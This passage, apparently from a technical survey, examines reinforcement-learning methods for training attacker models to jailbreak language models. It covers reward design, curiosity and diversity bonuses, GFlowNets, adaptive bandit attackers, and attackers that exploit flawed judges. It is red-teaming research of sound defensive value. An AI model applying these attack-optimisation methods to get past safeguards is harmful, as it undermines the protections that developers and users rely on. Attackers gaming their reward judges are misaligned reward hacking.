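With β = 0.1, a prompt that always succeeds gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over a prompt that always fails. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 7. The starting model also matters. If the reference model would write a prompt that always succeeds once in a billion attempts, and nearly all other prompts fail, a factor of 22,000 raises its frequency to only about one in 45,000. Even an ideally trained attacker would rarely write it.

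The main algorithms differ in how they calculate the baseline and how far they move the weights. A2C and PPO train a second network, or an extra output of the attacker, to predict the reward. PPO also takes several steps on the same batch of prompts, and limits them by giving no credit for moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the attacker wrote the batch.

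### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO needs no network to predict the reward. The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, and each prompt's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The table shows four groups of four prompts. The first three groups use the reward values of Padmakumar and colleagues, where −0.2 means the output contains no usable attack. The table omits the KL penalty for simplicity.

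| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 1, 0, 0, −0.2 | 1.71, −0.43, −0.43, −0.85 |
| All failed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All failed, one unusable | 0, 0, 0, −0.2 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| All failed, with partial scores | 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.03 | 0, 1.62, −0.97, −0.65 |

In the first group, the successful prompt becomes more likely and the others less likely. In the second, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The same would happen with a group of four successes. The attacker learns only to write in the required format from the third group.

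Such groups are common when the target is hard to attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight fails completely 92% of the time. At 34%, roughly the success rate of Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker before training, only 4% of groups fail completely. The real share would be higher because some goals are much harder than others.

One way around this is to start with an easier target. The attacker learns what an attack looks like while it succeeds often, then moves to the harder target with a better chance of occasional success. Paulus and colleagues did the same in supervised training, with a warm start on Vicuna-13B.

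Partial scores are another remedy. None of the prompts in the fourth group worked, but one came closer than the others. It receives almost as large an advantage as the outright success in the first group because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. The drawback of this division is that if the small differences are only noise in the judge's scores, the attacker learns from the noise as strongly as it would from real differences.

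### The PPO attacker that failed

Paulus and colleagues tried PPO as an alternative way to train AdvPrompter. To check their setup, they first trained on a single goal against Vicuna-7B, and the attacker produced a suffix that worked. When they trained on the full set of goals, the loss fell much less than it did with AdvPrompter's own training method, and the attack success rate did not improve.

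They suggest two reasons. The attacker has to choose among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens at each step, whereas earlier work on prompts used vocabularies of 50 to 200. They also say rewards are sparse, because few suffixes break the target.

Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning improved attackers built on both GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3, which has about 150,000. Sparse rewards are an even weaker explanation. The reward in this experiment was one minus the loss on the compliant opening, so every suffix got a graded score whether or not it worked. Padmakumar and colleagues also succeeded with only three reward values.

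The PPO attacker's small number of training attempts might explain more. According to its pseudocode and settings, it wrote one suffix per goal in each of 40 passes, which comes to 12,480 suffixes for the 312 goals in AdvPrompter's training set. AdvPrompter's search scored about 17.5 million candidates, most of them incomplete. Padmakumar and colleagues trained for three passes over 36,220 inputs, or more than 100,000 inputs in total, with several attacks for each.

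The PPO attacker also had a poor starting point. It was a plain Llama-2 without chat training, and it could only add up to 30 tokens to a request without changing the original wording. Perez and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from successful questions, and Padmakumar and colleagues started from one that could follow detailed instructions for writing an attack. Nobody appears to have tested these differences separately, so the reason for the failure is still uncertain.

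### Training a small controller instead

Some systems use reinforcement learning without training a language model. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) studied one in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. It trains a small neural network, called the controller, which reads a numerical summary of the current prompt template and picks one of five actions: write something similar, combine two templates, expand, shorten or rephrase. A helper language model then rewrites the template accordingly. The software inserts harmful questions into the new template, sends them to the target and computes a reward from the replies. Each episode consists of a fixed number of these steps.

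The reward measures how close the target's reply is in meaning to a reference reply from a Vicuna model without safety training. The dense version is the average similarity, a number between 0 and 1. The sparse version gives 1 if the similarity is above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. An attack counts as a success if the similarity is at least 0.7 and the reply contains no refusal words. The table shows the success rates, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs for the two rewards.

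| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The results for dense rewards and longer episodes are mixed, although the paper's abstract describes them as the main drivers of success. Dense rewards did better against the two Llama models, though the intervals overlap. Sparse rewards did better against Qwen and Tiny-aya, by margins well outside the intervals. Longer episodes helped against the Llama models, but Qwen was most vulnerable to the shortest episodes, which had five steps, and episode length made little difference for Tiny-aya.

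Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards fail when a target refuses often, because the controller then gets almost nothing but zeros. Another of their experiments supports this: when they put safety filters in front of and behind the target, which blocks more attempts, dense rewards did better with every combination of target and filter. But the explanation does not fit Qwen, which complied with unmodified requests about as rarely as the smaller Llama did. Dense rewards seem to be a safer choice when successes are rare, but they can steer the controller towards replies that resemble the reference without crossing the threshold.

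Two other findings are relevant to the failure of AdvPrompter's PPO. Doubling the number of actions from five to ten made the controller worse with the same amount of training, which supports Paulus and colleagues' point about large action spaces. A language model can handle far more actions because its earlier training has made most tokens unlikely in any given context, whereas a new controller has no earlier training to narrow its choices. Training on 20 harmful questions also worked better than training on all 520 in AdvBench, much as PPO worked for one goal but not for many.

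All of these results depend on similarity to a reference reply, which is a poor measure of harm. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reference replies may be refusals. Matching one of these could count as a success.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, use a controller with 17 actions, ten of them persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority or emotion. Their reward is based on the target's attention scores, which show how much each part of the input influences the reply. Among 100 hand-checked attacks on Qwen3-8B, successful ones tended to draw less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in the model's reasoning. They fitted a straight line to separate successes from failures on these two measures. The reward is the distance from that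 line, so even a failed attack gets an informative score.

The part of this controller that picks the actions has only about 71,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. Perez and colleagues, by contrast, trained on 128 of Google's TPU machines, even though they froze 80% of Gopher's layers. A controller also has little need for a language model with trainable weights, because the helper only has to follow instructions. The helper can be a closed model behind a paid service, and Lin and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example.

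But this doesn't remove every need for open weights. Lin and colleagues' reward requires the target's attention scores, which closed services do not provide, so the controller has to train against an open model. The helper also has to comply with requests to write attacks, and its provider may object. The controller can only combine the rewrites on its list, while a trained language model can learn kinds of attack that its developers did not think of.

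### How attackers exploit the judge

The policy gradient treats a judge's mistake the same as a real failure of the target. Suppose one kind of prompt breaks the target 30% of the time, and the judge flags exactly those replies. Another kind never breaks the target, but the judge wrongly flags 95% of the replies. Their average scores are 0.3 and 0.95, so training favours the second kind.

Casper and colleagues saw this happen with a judge they trained, for comparison with their own, on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. The attacker got this judge to classify 95% of GPT-3's completions as false, compared with 61% of GPT-3's ordinary output, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim, and the judge's only labels were true and false.

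The CREAK judge was easier to exploit, even though it recognised 75% of false claims in validation, compared with 44% for the judge that Casper and colleagues built from GPT-3's own output. Accuracy on ordinary claims evidently does little to predict how a judge handles the strange text that an attacker learns to produce.

Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label with making their judge more robust. The label can't be enough by itself, because they also trained judges on ChatGPT's labels, which used the same three categories, and attackers exploited those judges just as easily. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the statements, so label quality may matter as much as the choice of categories.

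Judges can also learn accidental patterns from their training data. Perez and colleagues found that their classifier rated the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In its training conversations, the person trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so the classifier had learned to associate the first speaker with offence. Putting a greeting before each question corrected the ratings. This flaw affected the scoring of questions and not the reward, but the attacker could easily have exploited a similar flaw in the scoring of replies.

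Simple rules also have weaknesses. In Padmakumar and colleagues' early single-goal experiments, the malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code. In one published success, the attacker asks for a simple script to monitor network traffic, and the target replies with an ordinary script and a warning to get permission first. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they elicited was broader than the dangerous behaviour they had in mind.

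The judge can also miss real failures. The attacker then gets no reward for the prompts that caused them and may stop writing such prompts. Checking the reported successes by hand will not reveal this problem, because the missed failures are not among them. It is more useful to score the finished attacker with a judge that was not used to train it.

### NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA included such a test in their main experiment. They wanted an attacker that could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a description in plain language. Their goals came from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for weaknesses. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 15 goals, most of which involved offensive content such as insults, threats and slurs. Another six goals were for testing only:

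- malware
- raw control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal
- code that exploits a template system called Jinja to run commands on someone else's machine
- Python, Ruby and Rust code that imports packages which do not exist (three separate goals)

For each goal, a much larger Qwen model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for the judge. The attacker's instructions combined an example with a disguise. The untrained Qwen3-8B was a fairly strong baseline because these instructions already suggested how to attack. The judge during training was either Qwen3-8B or the target itself, and using the target generally worked better.

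The success rate reached 85% on the 15 training goals. The larger Qwen model did the final scoring for these goals, so the attacker had not trained against that judge. But the rubrics were the same as in training, and any loophole in them could still have raised the score.

The six test goals are better protected against this problem because Garak's own detectors scored them, using text patterns and other programmed rules that had no role in training. The same attacker succeeded on 29.35% of attempts at these goals, up from 20.87% without training, and the best version trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8%. The scoring may partly explain why these gains are smaller than those on the training goals, since a detector can miss a success that takes an unexpected form or count an unrecognised refusal as a success.

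Some results also suggest that the attacker became too specialised. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some test goals peaked earlier, and more than one pass may already have been too many. On other test goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the larger Qwen model had changed the goal so much while preparing the instructions that the attacker was no longer pursuing what the detector checked for.

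## Rewarding new attacks: curiosity and other diversity methods

A developer who wants to fix a target needs examples of many different failures, but an attacker that learns only from its success rate tends to produce the same few. This problem is called mode collapse because the attacker writes prompts from only one or two modes, the separate groups of prompts that work. Perez and colleagues' repetitive "invisible" questions were one example.

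More recent attackers also lose variety during training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Over three training runs, the single-attempt success rate on goals outside the training set rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same goal fell by 37 to 39%. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions made up 14% of the successes early in training and 63% at the end. In two of the runs, variety rose by up to 41% and 66% before falling, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline.

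### Why the attacker repeats itself

Suppose that prompts a and b both succeed every time. An attacker that writes each of them half the time has an expected score of 1, and so does an attacker that writes only a. The objective therefore doesn't favor variety, and the outcome depends on luck. If the attacker happens to write a first, training makes a more likely, so the attacker writes it more often and gets more reward for it. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) attribute mode collapse to this convergence and to the lack of any reward for trying something new.

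A follow-up experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that attacks most resembling a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most resembling a failure. An attacker that optimizes for reward will therefore drift towards attacks like its earlier successes.

A stronger KL penalty does not solve this. For any two prompts, the best possible attacker under this penalty has

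π(a) / π(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

If a and b succeed equally often, the last factor is 1 for any β. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write a as b, the trained attacker will be too. A stronger penalty therefore cannot even out the probabilities of equally successful prompts, and it adds variety mostly by bringing back prompts that fail.

If the penalty is weak, even an attacker that had learned its objective perfectly would write little except the top-scoring prompts. With β = 0.001, the value that Hong and colleagues used, a prompt's relative probability rises by a factor of about 22,000 if its average score is just 0.01 higher. They also tried higher and lower values of β. The higher ones gave more variety but fewer successes, and none did well on both.

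Raising the sampling temperature is another common way to get more varied text. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, a 90/10 choice between two tokens becomes 75/25. But if training also uses this temperature, the attacker can return to 90/10 by learning an underlying preference of about 99/1. The added randomness also doesn't depend on what the attacker has already tried. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 made the prompts more varied, but much less so than rewarding novelty directly.

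### The curiosity reward

The idea of rewarding novelty comes from reinforcement learning for games and robots, where researchers call it curiosity. Hong and colleagues added three terms to the usual objective:

J = E[ R(p) − β log( π(p | z) / π_ref(p | z) ) − λ_E log π(p | z) − λ_N N(p) − λ_C C(p) ]

Here z is the attacker's input, which contains no goal. In most experiments, it is a numbered list of three ordinary instructions from a public dataset, and the attacker writes the fourth. The new terms are an entropy bonus and two penalties for resembling earlier prompts, N(p) for similar wording and C(p) for similar meaning.

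The entropy bonus, −log π(p | z), is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. Its weight λ_E was 0.01, ten times the weight of the KL penalty. Without the other two new terms, the best possible attacker would write each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(p | z)^( β / (β + λ_E) ) × exp( R(p) / (β + λ_E) )

With these weights, the reference model's 100-to-1 preference shrinks to about 1.5 to 1, and a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies a prompt's relative probability by 2.5 instead of 22,000. The entropy bonus helped only a little in practice, although by the formula it should nearly eliminate mode collapse by itself. The formula describes an attacker that has finished learning about every possible prompt, whereas a real attacker learns only from the prompts it writes and may never try most of the others.

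The wording penalty N(p) uses SelfBLEU, which measures how many of a prompt's short word sequences, or n-grams, also occur in earlier prompts. "Name three birds that live near the desert" shares six of its seven two-word sequences with "Name three birds that live near the coast". "Which seabirds nest on cliffs?" shares none with the coast prompt, although it asks for much the same thing.

The meaning penalty C(p) is meant to catch such paraphrases. A separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and that of each earlier prompt. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The published formula sums the similarities, but Hong and colleagues say the result lies between 0 and 1, so the software presumably averages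 them.

Both penalties compare the prompt with everything the attacker has written since training began. The table shows how this can reverse the ranking of two prompts. It uses Hong and colleagues' weights (1 for each penalty and 0.01 for the entropy bonus) and made-up similarities. It omits the KL penalty, which is tiny here.

| | Familiar prompt | Fresh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
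| Overlap in wording with earlier prompts | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning to earlier prompts | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Entropy bonus (probability 1 in 100 and 1 in a million) | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Total reward | −0.15 | 0.54 |

If these two prompts make up a batch, their average reward is about 0.19. The familiar prompt's reward is below that average, so training makes the attacker less likely to generate it, even though it does better against the target.

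The fresh prompt loses its advantage once it is in the record. An exact repeat then has a wording overlap of 1, and its total reward drops to about −0.36. The attacker therefore has to keep finding new prompts to get a high reward.

### Results on GPT-2, Dolly and Llama-2

Hong and colleagues used PPO to train the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million weights, as their attacker. In the simplest task, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and a second GPT-2 continued the text. The other main targets were a GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight Dolly, both fine-tuned to follow instructions. The judge was a hate-speech classifier. The researchers scored every prompt from training, about 100,000 for the reviews and 40,000 for the instructions, so their results describe what the search found rather than what the finished attacker writes.

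On film reviews, the curious attacker drew toxic text about as often as plain reinforcement learning did, but with much more varied prompts. Against the instruction-following targets, it also had more successes. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts are harder to find against these targets, so exploration helps more. They also tested an attacker whose bonus, modelled on Casper and colleagues' method, rewarded varied replies instead of varied prompts. This attacker tended to reuse prompts that drew a different toxic reply each time.

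They then removed parts of the reward in the film-review task. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved the success rate and the variety of meaning, but not the variety of wording. The wording penalty improved both kinds of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered the success rate considerably.

The result against Llama-2-7B-chat is less convincing. Llama-2 has safety training, and its developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test, but the curious attacker found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier rated as toxic. The paper's main text shows four of them, and most of the replies are odd but harmless. One reply, that a language model cannot become a doctor, was given a 94% probability of being toxic by the classifier. Another was that college football is not a safe sport. Only one reply, which denies that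 a Chinese cook has a personal life, is arguably insulting. Llama-2 had instructions to explain what was wrong with any question that made no sense, and the attacker seems to have learned to elicit these explanations because the classifier rated them as toxic.

Rewarding novelty can make a judge's errors harder to notice. Without a novelty reward, an attacker that exploits an error repeats one suspicious prompt. The reward pushes the attacker to trigger the same error in many different ways.

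Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke Llama-2. None of their 100 attempts succeeded, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence for automated red teaming. But if the attacker model again wrote about 40,000 prompts, only 0.5% of them (196) succeeded. At that rate, people would have a 61% chance of failing in all 100 attempts.

### When novelty is the only reward left

Other groups got worse results from curiosity on targets with safety training. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used curiosity to train an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and Llama-2-7B-chat. None of its prompts drew a harmful reply from either model, according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The prompts were varied, though, with an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.85 on Llama-2.

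One would expect this when nearly every attack fails. An attacker without a novelty bonus learns nothing from a group of failures, but one with the bonus learns to write unusual prompts, whether or not they are any closer to working. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which the attacker starts optimising the other terms in its reward when almost every reply is safe.

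Padmakumar and colleagues had mixed results when they rewarded their general-purpose attacker equally for success and novelty. In one case, the novelty reward slightly lowered the success rate on the training goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks were more varied than those of the untrained model. With some other settings, training collapsed, and they could not explain why.

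Multiplying an attack's score by its novelty, instead of adding the two, is one way to stop novelty from making up for failure. Suppose a new attack fails, with a score of 0 and a novelty of 0.9, while a familiar one has a score of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.1. Adding gives both attacks a reward of 0.9. Multiplying gives the failed attack 0 and the familiar one 0.08. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI multiply their rewards for this reason, though when every attack in a group fails completely, all the rewards are 0 and the attacker again learns nothing from the group.

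### Choosing varied goals first

Beutel and colleagues get much of their variety from goals generated before the attacker is involved. A language model writes a long list of goals, or converts existing red-teaming conversations into goals, and adds a criterion for judging whether each one is met. The attacker gets a reward only for meeting the goal it was given, so a prompt that works for one goal is of little use for the others. It also gets an example attack for each goal, which usually fails, and a reward for staying close to that example. Since the examples differ, this makes the attacks more varied.

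The attacks can still share a style. For instance, the attacker might ask for a satirical newspaper column on every topic. To discourage this, Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make five attempts at each goal in training. It could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and each new attempt earned

1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt)

An attacker could earn this reward by no longer pursuing the goal, so the method removes the goal from the embeddings before comparing them. Suppose an embedding has only two directions, one for the goal and one for the style, and the first attempt is at (0.8, 0.6). A second attempt at (0.2, 0.98) keeps the style and drops most of the goal. With both directions included, the similarity is 0.75, so the second attempt would earn 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With the goal direction removed, the similarity is 1 and the reward is 0. Real embeddings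 have many directions, and the software uses the example attacks in the batch to work out which ones to remove.

The table gives the jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and variety is measured as cosine distance. An attack counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
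|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity method's results had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across the three runs. Two runs above 90% and one near 20% would give roughly that spread, so one run may have mostly failed.

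The last three attackers have lower success rates when judged by their assigned goals. The attacker with one attempt met its goal 15% of the time and the two with several attempts 3%, compared with 1% for curiosity and 0% for plain reinforcement learning. The jailbreak reward averaged the scores from the goal's judge and the moderation classifier, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the classifier's score.

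The prompt-injection experiment avoids this problem because the goal's judge was the only measure of success. For attackers with several attempts, the style reward raised the variety of style from 0.50 to 0.62, while their success rate fell from 42% to 35%. The gain in variety is uncertain because, without the style reward, variety had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the three runs. The clearer benefit is that only the attackers trained on several attempts kept finding more varied attacks as they made more attempts.

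### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues changed the training objective instead of adding a bonus. Their attacker is a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. It minimises

L(p) = ( log Z + log π(p) − log R(p) )²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts. Suppose there are only three prompts, with rewards of 4, 4 and 2, so Z should be 10 and the probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%. If the attacker writes them 70%, 10% and 20% of the time, the losses are 0.31, 1.92 and 0. Training makes the first prompt less likely, even though no other prompt has a higher reward, and makes the neglected second one more likely.

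The reward combines the judge's estimate T(p) that the reply is harmful with the reference model's probability for the prompt:

R(p) = T(p)^(1/β) × π_ref(p)^(1/γ)

In theory, an attacker with a KL penalty should reach a similar distribution, so much of the difference is in how the attacker is trained. A policy gradient needs prompts that the current attacker has just written, while the GFlowNet's loss applies to any prompt. Lee and colleagues could therefore add a replay buffer like AdvPrompter's, which makes the attacker less likely to forget one kind of attack while it learns another.

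The result is very sensitive to β. If the judge scores two equally natural prompts 0.9 and 0.7, the attacker should sample the first 1.3 times as often as the second when β = 1, 12 times as often when β = 0.1, and about 80 billion times as often when β = 0.01. Lee and colleagues found that, across this range, the GFlowNet lost much of either its variety or its success.

They solved this with a second stage of training. They saved every prompt from the first stage that was natural enough and harmful enough, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each saved prompt counted equally, so small differences in reward no longer mattered. Against Llama-2, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

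| Attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with five examples | 18.3% |
| Supervised, on existing harmful prompts | 3.9% |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient | 98.5% |
| PPO with curiosity | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% |

REINFORCE has the highest success rate because it produces almost the same prompt every time. Against Llama-2, the two-stage attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time with an average cosine distance of 0.68. The curiosity-trained attacker's failed prompts were more varied but much less useful. Lee and colleagues also tried curiosity for the first stage, but it found no successful prompts to save.

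Llama Guard both supplied the rewards and measured the results, so any mistakes it makes inflate the attacker's measured success. Whether the attacks work on other targets and how useful the prompts are for safety training are separate questions.

### Making old attacks stop working

A GFlowNet attacker can still settle on a single subject. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives three prompts from such an attacker as examples, and all three ask how to find out where someone lives. To prevent this, after each round of training the method fine-tunes the target to refuse the prompts that have worked so far. It then resets the attacker to its original weights and empties its replay buffer. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. After the last round, a final attacker learns from the successful attacks of all the rounds. Variety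 stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added less than 6% to the training time.

Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet by safety-training one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts, then attacking each copy with the other attacker's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded on 31.28% of attempts against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet succeeded on 0.07% against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. These figures come from different attackers facing different targets, although the abstract describes them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%. The results suggest that Active Attacks finds nearly all the attacks the GFlowNet finds, and many more.

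Llama Guard, the judge, may have wrongly flagged some of the additional attacks. As the target learns to refuse real attacks, wrongly flagged prompts account for more of the remaining reward. One such prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether it is wrong to want to hurt people. Llama Guard classifies it under violent crime, but a sensible answer would do no harm.

Tava's follow-up experiment tested part of this idea on the GRPO attacker. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a fixed target had kept 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for one whose target learned to refuse successful attacks. Updating the target only delayed the narrowing, possibly because Tava did not reset the attacker between rounds. Each version had only one training run.

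### Searching for strategies instead of prompts

Auto-RT, by Liu and colleagues, divides the attack between two copies of Vicuna-7B. One writes a general strategy without seeing a particular goal, and the other applies the strategy to each goal. Only the first copy is trained, using PPO. Before sending a request to the target, Auto-RT checks that the strategy is not too similar to earlier ones and that the rewritten request keeps the original goal. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. Novelty therefore adds no reward, and a new strategy still has to break the target.

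To get partial scores, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target on harmful replies to weaken its safety training. An attack scores 0 if it fails against the weakened copy, 1 if it breaks only the copy and 2 if it breaks both models. If the copy is too weak, attacks that have little to do with the real target will score points. To avoid this, they made a series of increasingly weak copies and looked for attacks that worked on one copy but failed on a weaker one. They chose the last copy before such reversals became common. Making a weakened copy requires the target's weights, unless another model can stand in for the target, although Liu and colleagues describe Auto-RT as needing only the target's replies.

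The table shows the success rates on goals outside the training set, averaged over each method's 100 best strategies.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Few-shot | Imitation of successes | PPO | Auto-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.80% | 29.58% | 36.90% | 31.95% | 56.40% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.60% | 20.80% | 36.08% | 17.80% | 55.35% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.45% | 6.84% | 6.67% | 0.50% | 13.50% |

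Liu and colleagues picked the 100 best strategies by their results on these same goals, which makes every method look better than it would on new goals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report gains of up to 16.63% in the version published at the ICLR conference. The earlier results show a lead of 19.5 percentage points over the next-best method on Vicuna-7B, so either the experiments changed or the two figures measure different things.

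### What the diversity metrics capture

Most of these results measure variety by the cosine distance between embeddings, which partly reflects the length of the attacks. Before any training, Tava found average distances of 0.24 to 0.26 between short attacks on the same goal and 0.20 to 0.21 between long ones. Training roughly doubled the length of the attacks in two of the three runs, which made them look more alike. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%. Beutel and colleagues' attackers also learned to add arbitrary text to make their prompts look different, until a length penalty discouraged it.

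A higher score also does not guarantee that a person would see much variety. In Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, curiosity scored four times as high as plain reinforcement learning, but they found its attacks fairly uniform when they read them.

Yun and colleagues had the same doubt about cosine distance and proposed a measure based on Llama Guard's harm categories. It is the share of prompt pairs in which the two prompts fall into different categories. If 90% of the prompts concern privacy and 10% concern violence, the score is 0.18. Prompts spread evenly over ten categories would score 0.90. By this measure, Yun and colleagues found that the GFlowNet and curious attackers were much less varied than their cosine distances suggested.

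Categories classify attacks by the request they contain, not by how they get past the target's safety training. An attacker that put the same fictional frame around requests from ten categories would score 0.90, even if a single fix could stop all of them. Beutel and colleagues' measure of style would pick up the repeated frame. But it could also score two frames as different because of their wording, even if both work for the same reason, such as the target failing to detect a harmful request inside a story.

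A more direct test is to fix the target against some of the attacks and see whether the others still work. Liu and colleagues defended each target against the strategies from a first round, then attacked it again. On Vicuna-7B, Auto-RT's success rate fell from 56.40% to 46.80%, while imitation's fell from 36.90% to 5.24%. The imitation strategies apparently exploited the same few weaknesses in the target, which one set of defences could remove. The comparison between Active Attacks and the GFlowNet is similar. Neither test can fully separate the variety of the attacks from the quality of the fix, since a defence that memorises particular prompts will make even similar attacks look different.

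### Easy targets

The clearest results for curiosity come from tests on GPT-2 and Dolly, which were not trained to avoid toxic replies, using a judge that checked only for hate speech. These results show that a novelty reward makes an attacker explore more when successes are common, but they provide little evidence about targets that usually refuse.

The GFlowNet and Active Attacks experiments used targets with safety training, but all of them had 8 billion weights or fewer. The attackers also had no assigned goals, so they could look for whatever harmful requests the target was most willing to answer. Gemma-2b-it gave harmful replies to 18% of prompts from an untrained model given five examples, which suggests that some such requests were easy to find. Auto-RT had to pursue assigned goals, but Vicuna-7B complied with about a quarter of them without any attack.

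Of the groups covered here, only Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker against a large commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023. Their prompt-injection goals were mostly harmless tasks that the user had not asked for, such as adding a link or replying in a certain style.

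## Attackers that adapt, and defenders trained against them

Most of the attackers described so far stop learning before the attack begins. If they fail at a goal, they can only try again with the same weights. The target usually stays the same too, although the point of finding its failures is to fix them. Some newer attackers keep adapting while they attack, and some developers train the target alongside the attacker.

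### Choosing among ready-made attackers

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each for a different attack style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. During an attack, a selection rule picks an adapter, which writes a prompt. A small version of Llama Guard then classifies the target's reply as safe or unsafe, and the rule uses the result when choosing the next adapter.

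Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. One of the two rules that Ziakas and colleagues tested, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the style with the highest value of

(successes / n) + √2 × √( ln t / n )

where n is the number of attempts with that style and t is the number of attempts with all styles. The second term favours styles with few attempts. Suppose that after 50 attempts, role play has worked in 10 out of 20 and slang in neither of two. Role play scores 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13 and slang scores 0 + 1.98 = 1.98, so the next attempt uses slang. The other rule, ε-greedy, picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

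The adapters were trained without a target model. They earned a reward of 1 whenever Llama Guard classified their prompt as unsafe. Training this way takes little compute and doesn't tie the adapters to a particular model, but it rewards prompts that sound harmful even if they wouldn't work on a target. The attacker can therefore adapt to a target only through the selection rule.

That rule adds little to training in a test with one attempt per goal. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an untrained Mistral-7B with randomly chosen styles succeeded on 38.5% of goals. Selection alone raised this to 50.9%, training alone to 55.8%, and both together to 58.7%. Red-Bandit does better when it can make several attempts. Its ASR@10 against Llama-2-7B-chat was 99.0% with UCB, compared with 46.1% for AdvPrompter after its warm start. Both figures come from keyword matching, which is particularly doubtful here because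 a target that answers in slang or dialect may refuse without using a stock phrase.

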